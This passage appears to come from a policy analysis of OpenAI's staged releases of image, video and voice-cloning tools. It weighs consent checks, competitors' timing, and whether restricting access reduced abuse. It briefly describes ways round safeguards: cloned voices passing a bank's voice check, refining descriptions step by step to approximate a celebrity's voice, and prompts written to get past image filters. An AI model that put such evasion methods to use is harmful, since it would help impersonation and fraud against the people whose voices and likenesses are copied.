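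Something similar has worked against a bank. Lloyds Bank's telephone system asked callers to say a set phrase, and in 2023 the Vice journalist Joseph Cox got into his own account by playing the phrase in an AI copy of his voice. One case is not enough to estimate how often such checks fail, and OpenAI may look for signs of generated speech that the bank's system missed. Still, the case shows that a set phrase in the right voice does not prove the person is speaking.

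The guide gives no error rates for the speaker comparison. To measure them, OpenAI could collect recordings from 100 volunteers, clone their voices with several commercial tools, and submit both the real and cloned recordings. It would need to publish how many clones passed and how many real speakers the check rejected, since a stricter check would lower the first number and raise the second.

A strict check could also exclude patients who, like Alexis Bogan, have only an old recording of their voice. In 2024, OpenAI talked about freer access for medical providers, but the October 2026 guide describes no exception for patients.

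### Voices from a written description

On 16 October 2026, OpenAI let all API customers create voices from written descriptions, without a recording. For example, a developer can ask for a warm, adult, mid-range voice with an American accent, then save it and use it with GPT-Live. Creating a voice is free, and the description can be up to 2,000 characters long, according to OpenAI's *Create voice*.

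The rules differ from those for cloning in several ways.

| | 2024 preview | Voice from a recording, October 2026 | Voice from a description, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use it | About ten developers | Eligible customers | All API customers |
| Consent | The partner obtains it from the speaker | The speaker reads a fixed sentence | No recording needed |
| Source of the voice | 15-second sample | Sample of up to 60 seconds | Written description |
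| Limit per organisation | None announced | 20 voices | 100 voices |

OpenAI has a good reason to be less strict about voices created from descriptions. A parent won't mistake an invented voice for their child's unless the two happen to be very similar, and it is hard to reproduce a particular private person's voice with a few adjectives. OpenAI also forbids children's voices and tells developers not to request the voice of a named person, public figure or fictional character. Developers must tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated and leave any watermark in place.

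Famous voices are a harder case. A developer could describe a celebrity's accent, age, pitch and hoarseness without naming them, listen to the result, and change one quality at a time until the voice was close. Red teamers had used similarly indirect descriptions to get pictures of public figures from DALL-E 3. The guide recommends changing one quality at a time as a way to find a suitable voice, but it gives no test of how closely a description can approach a real person's voice.

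OpenAI has also relaxed the preview's ban on tools that let individual users create their own voices. According to the guide, the limit of 100 described voices includes those an application creates for its customers, so developers can now build such tools. OpenAI may therefore not know the people writing the descriptions.

From 2 November, any organisation could also connect GPT-Live to a phone number and have it make calls. GPT-Live costs five cents a minute, so a thousand one-minute calls cost $50, plus charges for the phone line and any other model used. A preset voice is enough to pose as a bank clerk, so cheap calls probably add more to the risk of fraud than the wider choice of voices does.

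### Did OpenAI build the two safeguards it named in 2024?

The two safeguards were a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and the no-go list.

The consent recording is recognisably the first of these. The speaker records a deliberate statement, which is compared with the sample. How reliably this verifies consent depends on how well it detects copied voices, and OpenAI gives no figure for this in the guide.

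Neither the guide nor the instructions for creating a voice mention a no-go list. OpenAI could be running one without describing it, perhaps to avoid helping people get around it. For cloned voices, the consent check already blocks some of the same impersonations, since an impostor who has only an old interview can't supply the celebrity's consent. A list would add a second barrier if the impostor faked the consent recording.

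The list matters more for voices created from a description, because they have no original speaker whose consent OpenAI could check. OpenAI could compare each new voice with those of prominent people before saving it. But as the Sky dispute showed, a comparison can't establish whether a resemblance is deliberate.

### What evidence accompanied the wider access?

In June 2024 OpenAI wrote that small deployments were helping to inform its safeguards. By December 2025, 21 months had passed since the announcement, but Salama reported none of OpenAI's experience from that period.

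The figures in Salama's post were about quality. For instance, the new text-to-speech model made roughly 35% fewer word errors than its predecessor on two speech benchmarks. Custom voices had also become more faithful to the original sample. These improvements make the product better, but they also make a stolen voice more convincing, so a reliable consent check is needed even more.

OpenAI did not report how many speakers complained during the preview, how often partners broke the rules, or whether its watermark had helped trace a recording. It had already proposed checking the speaker's consent when it announced the preview, so that idea did not come from the preview itself. Partners may have helped improve the procedure, but OpenAI did not describe any change that came from them.

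The October 2026 announcement of described voices covered their price and how to use them but gave no safety results. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several system cards from that autumn, including one for GPT-Live-1.1, but none specifically for custom voices. The 2024 preview could not have provided much evidence about described voices, because its partners worked with recordings of real people.

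## How much did rivals affect the timing, and did holding back prevent harm?

While OpenAI restricted its three systems, other companies opened similar ones. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hurry. People OpenAI turned away could often use those other systems instead, which limited how much harm its restrictions could prevent.

### What rivals released, and when

Midjourney, an independent lab in San Francisco, opened the beta of its image generator to everyone on 12 July 2022, eight days before OpenAI began inviting a million people to use DALL-E 2. On 22 August the London startup Stability AI made its own generator, Stable Diffusion, public. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, pointed out that Stability had released the whole model, so anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home. Stable Diffusion would also draw prominent people, which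 OpenAI prohibited, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*.

The startup Runway was the first to release a video generator to the public, in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Google and Runway race to generate AI video* (2025). Several competitors released theirs in the summer of 2024, while OpenAI was still showing Sora to a few hundred artists. Runway opened a newer model, Gen-3 Alpha, to paying customers two weeks after announcing it, according to The Decoder's *Runway's Sora competitor Gen-3 Alpha now available*. In December, the Chinese company Tencent released HunyuanVideo as open source, according to Zheng's *Tencent Brings Out Open Source Text-to-Video Tool to Rival OpenAI's Sora* (2024). *Open Video Gen Closes the Gap* describes a test in which 60 people judged videos made from 1,533 prompts and preferred HunyuanVideo overall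 to Gen-3 and to a model from Luma Labs. The test did not include Sora.

The public could copy voices well before OpenAI announced Voice Engine. In 2020 a pseudonymous developer opened 15.ai, a free site that imitated fictional characters, and named it after the claim that 15 seconds of audio were enough to clone a voice. The voice company ElevenLabs opened its beta in January 2023. Its users had been recreating real people's voices for more than a year by April 2024, when Wright wrote that ElevenLabs could not do this. xAI began offering voice cloning to developers in May 2026, according to LatestLY's *xAI Voice Cloning API Launched*.

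| Medium | Date | OpenAI | Rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | April 2022 | Preview of DALL-E 2 | |
| Images | 12 July 2022 | | Midjourney opens its beta |
| Images | 20 July 2022 | Invitations to 1 million people begin | |
| Images | 22 August 2022 | | Stability releases Stable Diffusion |
| Images | 19 September 2022 | Users can edit photos of faces again | |
| Images | 28 September 2022 | End of the waitlist | |
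| Video | 2023 | | Runway opens its first tool |
| Video | 15 February 2024 | Announcement of Sora | |
| Video | 10 June 2024 | | Kuaishou opens a beta of Kling |
| Video | 12 June 2024 | | Luma Labs releases Dream Machine |
| Video | 1 July 2024 | | Runway opens Gen-3 Alpha |
| Video | 3 December 2024 | | Tencent announces HunyuanVideo |
| Video | 9 December 2024 | Release of Sora | |
| Voice | January 2023 | | ElevenLabs opens its beta |
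| Voice | 29 March 2024 | Announcement of the Voice Engine preview | |
| Voice | 22 December 2025 | Broader access for eligible customers | |
| Voice | 1 May 2026 | | xAI launches voice cloning |

### Why closeness in time doesn't prove cause

OpenAI seems to have widened access to DALL-E 2 soon after rival image generators became available. It began inviting a million people eight days after Midjourney opened, brought back face uploads four weeks after Stable Diffusion came out, and ended the waitlist nine days later.

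But eight days is very little time to set prices, rewrite the rules on commercial use and prepare for a million users, so OpenAI had probably planned the July beta before Midjourney opened. It had already said in May that it hoped to admit people faster. Stable Diffusion could more easily have influenced the September decisions, because OpenAI had at least four weeks to react.

Some of these coincidences would happen even if rivals had no effect on timing. If rivals averaged one notable release a month, at random times, nearly a quarter of all dates would fall within eight days after one. About 70% would fall within 37 days, the gap between Stable Diffusion's release and the end of DALL-E 2's waitlist.

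Companies may also finish similar products at about the same time because they build on the same published research. Sometimes OpenAI influenced its rivals. Stability confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a principal inspiration for Stable Diffusion, according to Casper, Christoffersen and Yew in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*.

Voice cloning is the best evidence that competition alone did not determine when OpenAI released its tools. Rivals had a long lead, yet OpenAI waited 21 months after announcing Voice Engine before widening access, and it still chooses which customers can use it. OpenAI may have felt less pressure because its preset voices already satisfied most customers. OpenAI also kept Sora closed for five months after Runway opened Gen-3 Alpha.

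Runway's example also weakens the idea that high running costs forced OpenAI to wait. Runway's subscriptions started at $15 a month, and its standard plan covered about 62 seconds of video. OpenAI could have rationed Sora just as tightly, though Sora may have been more expensive to run.

### What OpenAI said about competition

Brundage told Vox in 2022 that some OpenAI researchers were excited to get DALL-E 2 out because others were catching up, which is the most direct evidence of motive. By June, Google had indeed announced a similar system and an independent version was open to everyone, according to the World Economic Forum's *Give this AI a few words of description* (2022).

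The remark is credible because it was slightly awkward for OpenAI and came from its own head of policy research. But Brundage was describing some researchers' enthusiasm for the April preview. Whoever approved the preview may have had other reasons, and the remark doesn't explain the later stages, which had not happened yet.

OpenAI had reasons besides competition to keep the preview so small. LAist, in an NPR story from July 2022, reported that OpenAI feared disinformation and worried that its servers would fail if too many people used DALL-E at once. It also reported that the exclusivity had created buzz.

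This suggests that a company can race its rivals and restrict access at the same time. By announcing a system early with a small preview and opening it later, the company gets credit for being first, and most of the prestige, without having to serve millions of people or let them test its safeguards. Vox quoted a paper by the AI company Anthropic that distinguished the prestige of announcing such models from the economic incentive to build them.

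### Can a closed preview speed up open rivals?

OpenAI had warned in DALL-E 2's system card that even a harmless preview could motivate others to invest in similar technology. Casper and colleagues think this is what happened. OpenAI showed that the idea worked and published many of the details, and less than five months later Stability released a comparable model with far weaker limits. They argue that even without the details, knowing that something is possible makes it easier to raise money for a copy.

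They also accuse OpenAI of barely mentioning copycats in its report on risks. The passage Vox quoted shows that OpenAI recognised the danger more clearly than this criticism suggests. But a waitlist could not prevent copying, because Stability's engineers needed only the paper and the published pictures to learn from DALL-E 2.

It is hard to say how much sooner Stable Diffusion appeared because of DALL-E 2. Stability had already supported the creation of LAION-5B, a large dataset for training image models, before it saw OpenAI's pictures. Casper and colleagues accept that generators of offensive images were probably inevitable and object mainly to how early they came.

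OpenAI ran much less of this risk with Voice Engine. It built the model in late 2022 but did not announce it until March 2024, when other companies were already selling voice cloning. The announcement may have drawn more attention to the technology, but investors could already see that cloning was possible.

### Arguments for and against restricting access

Brundage favored a limited release because a lot is unpredictable and it helps to get "in contact with reality". OpenAI later said the preview had improved its understanding of DALL-E 2's limitations. A preview works well for finding faults in the product, such as a filter that blocks harmless prompts. It is much less useful for learning about events outside the product, and testers could not have revealed what Stability would do.

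Casper and colleagues give a different reason to value delay, arguing that it improves the chances that regulation and safety work will keep up. OpenAI made a related argument in 2024, when it said it hoped the Voice Engine preview would start a dialogue about how society could adapt.

But delay helps only if institutions use the time. Eighteen days after the Biden robocall, the FCC ruled that an existing law covered AI-generated voices, so an actual harm may have moved it faster than years of warnings had. Casper and colleagues themselves describe police telling victims of sexual deepfakes to "go offline". A few more months would have helped those victims only if somebody had used the time to change how the police respond. Likewise, OpenAI's advice that banks abandon voice authentication made the delay useful only to the extent that banks followed it, and OpenAI did not report how many had.

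Other critics wanted developers to fix known problems before any release. Vox took this view of DALL-E 2's biases. Casper and colleagues went further and would require developers to narrow what a system can do, limit access to it and to the details needed to copy it, and show that its benefits outweigh its harms. They doubted that image generators had any fundamental social benefit beyond entertainment.

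A developer that waits for a fix may not be able to tell when the problem is solved. Ngo had told Vox that the field lacked standard measures of bias, so OpenAI could not have shown that it had solved that problem. Some other harms are easier to measure. Before release, a developer can set a maximum failure rate for sexual pictures of real people and test against it. The benefits of release also vary. Voice Engine helped Alexis Bogan recover her voice, which is more than entertainment, and she would have gone without it if OpenAI had withheld the tool until it was safe for everyone.

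#### Does one company's caution matter?

Casper and colleagues wrote that a technology is as accessible as its least restricted version. On this view, OpenAI's filters matter little to someone who can download Stable Diffusion. Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, welcomed this wider access. In *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque*, Smith (2023) quoted his prediction that people in countries such as India and Thailand would mostly use Stability's models instead of gated ones.

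Claburn reports in The Register that Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, conceded that open-source tools complicate efforts to limit voice cloning but thought it still worthwhile to press American companies for better safeguards. That view is sensible, because a restriction can do some good even if many people get around it.

How much harm OpenAI prevents by holding back depends on how many people switch to another tool. Suppose 1,000 people want to make a sexual picture of someone they know, and OpenAI stops all of them from using its tools to do it. If 900 succeed with another tool, OpenAI has prevented 100 cases, but if only 300 do, it has prevented 700.

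In August 2022, many people might not have bothered to install Stable Diffusion, because they needed a suitable computer and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* recommended Nvidia chips. But Stability also offered the model on a website, and in September the platform Hugging Face let anyone use it without signing up. That version had an automated filter for sexual content, so the easiest way to use the model still had some protection, and avoiding it took more work, at least for a while.

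#### Who should decide?

Mostaque also objected that OpenAI had too much control. In January 2023 he called its approach "fundamentally wrong" because it excluded people in Ukraine, and said an entire country would have had no access to such creative tools if OpenAI had been the only provider. OpenAI replied that conditions in certain countries made safe access difficult and that it was trying to add more. By then DALL-E 2 had no waitlist, so his complaint was more about permanent limits, such as excluded countries and blocked words, than about releasing in stages. *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI* also praised Stability for coming closer to "open AI" than OpenAI had.

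Casper and colleagues share the distrust of a few powerful developers but conclude nearly the opposite, that companies should be more reluctant to build such systems at all. Their position has the advantage of accounting for people who never use the tools. When Stability released its model, it also decided for everyone whose photo a stranger might use, and it could not take back downloaded copies.

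Even Stability, a strong supporter of open release, soon saw a need for some limits. In November 2022 it restricted sexual images in Stable Diffusion 2. Fortune (2022) reported that Mostaque told users the company had to choose between allowing images of children and allowing pornography, because allowing both would lead to disaster. Some users accused the company of censorship. The change did not stop people who already had the first version from using it.

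### Which tools did abusers use?

For images, the available comparison favours OpenAI's safeguards. Casper and colleagues found Reddit posts by people who had tried and failed to get pornography from DALL-E 2 with prompts such as "transparent swimsuit". OpenAI had often banned them. Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case of anyone making particularly offensive content with it.

Stable Diffusion's users had much less trouble. Stability supplied a safety classifier, but Casper and colleagues thought it worked poorly, and users could switch it off. Other free tools let them train the model to reproduce a particular person's appearance from three to five pictures. Reddit cited its rule against sharing intimate images without consent when it banned several forums for AI-generated pornography, including two with names based on Stable Diffusion's.

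These are anecdotes, and people who got past DALL-E 2's filters had a reason to keep quiet that people running Stable Diffusion at home didn't, because boasting could lose them their accounts. Researchers could get better evidence by taking a random sample of abusive pictures reported to police or websites and working out which tool made each one. Even so, the contrast in the anecdotes is large enough that OpenAI's restrictions probably kept a lot of abuse off its own system.

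It is much less certain whether OpenAI's restrictions reduced the total harm. OpenAI unveiled DALL-E 2 on 6 April (Fortune, 2022). Midjourney opened 97 days later and Stable Diffusion 138 days later, so OpenAI could limit access to this kind of image generator for only a few months. After that, its restrictions could still stop misuse by people who would not look for another tool, but could do little about someone determined enough to train Stable Diffusion on a former partner's holiday photos. Gizmodo noted in September that people had already used less restrictive generators to make and upload deepfaked pornography.

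### Where could a voice scammer go?

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* gives the best evidence on voices. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with products from six companies in March 2025 or shortly before, about a year into OpenAI's preview. Four of the companies (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only asked them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required only a name and an email address to open an account.

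Descript and Resemble AI did somewhat better. Descript asked for a recorded consent statement, but Consumer Reports found this easy to bypass.

The test covered only six companies and didn't measure how often scammers cloned voices. But it recreated the situation OpenAI was most worried about, in which someone has a recording of another person's voice but not their permission to clone it. A scammer whom OpenAI refused in 2024 could probably have cloned the same voice elsewhere within minutes. Holding back Voice Engine therefore probably did little to reduce fraud overall, although it did avoid adding another source of cloned voices.

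By May 2026, the rival company xAI offered a stricter consent check than OpenAI's without choosing its customers one by one. According to xAI's *Custom Voices*, the speaker reads a phrase aloud while software checks the words, and a second test compares the voice with the longer sample. xAI's *Clone your voice* shows a phrase of six unrelated words. If xAI changes the words each time, an impostor can't reuse an old consent recording, which might work with OpenAI's fixed sentence.

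xAI states flatly that nobody can clone another person's voice, but it gives no error rates. It also advertises the tool for people who have lost the ability to speak, many of whom could not read the phrase. The example still matters for judging OpenAI, because it shows that a company could offer cloning more widely and demand consent at the same time. Whether xAI's check is good enough is a separate matter, which an outside test like Consumer Reports' could settle.

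Fraud statistics are much weaker evidence of the effect of holding Voice Engine back. Americans lost nearly $3 billion to impostor scams in 2023, according to Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025). That total includes losses to impostors who used email, text messages or their own voices, so it doesn't show how much was lost to cloned voices. It also predates OpenAI's announcement of the preview. Even if losses rose sharply afterwards, that would not show whether a wider release would have increased them further.

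### What would a fair comparison need?

Researchers can't tell whether a restriction prevented harm unless they know what would have happened without it. The violation rates OpenAI published in May 2022 can't show this, because they describe one restricted system with no comparison group.

OpenAI had a good opportunity in July 2022 to test whether holding back access to DALL-E 2 prevented harm. It could not invite a million people at once, so it could have invited them in random order and compared those already admitted with those still waiting. It would have had to ask both groups, perhaps in an anonymous survey, about abuse with any company's tools. Otherwise, if someone gave up waiting and misused Stable Diffusion instead, OpenAI would have counted that as harm prevented.

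Such an experiment would have detected only a large effect. Suppose 500,000 people had access, another 500,000 were waiting, and one in 10,000 of those with access, or 50 people, made an abusive picture. If four fifths of the would-be abusers on the waitlist used another tool, 40 people in that group would make one, and a difference of ten could easily be chance. If only a fifth did, the number would be ten, and the benefit of the waitlist would be clear. Many people would also lie in a survey about making such pictures, which would make a small difference even harder to detect.

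Researchers could also have compared how reports of deceptive or sexual videos changed in Europe and the United States during the 81 days when Sora was available only in the latter. They would have had to allow for videos that crossed borders and for rival tools available in both places. The difference might have been tiny anyway, because OpenAI was also blocking most American users from uploading photos of people. Testing that block would have required two similar groups of subscribers, only one of which could upload such photos. OpenAI gave a pilot group that ability, but it published no comparison between those testers and other users.
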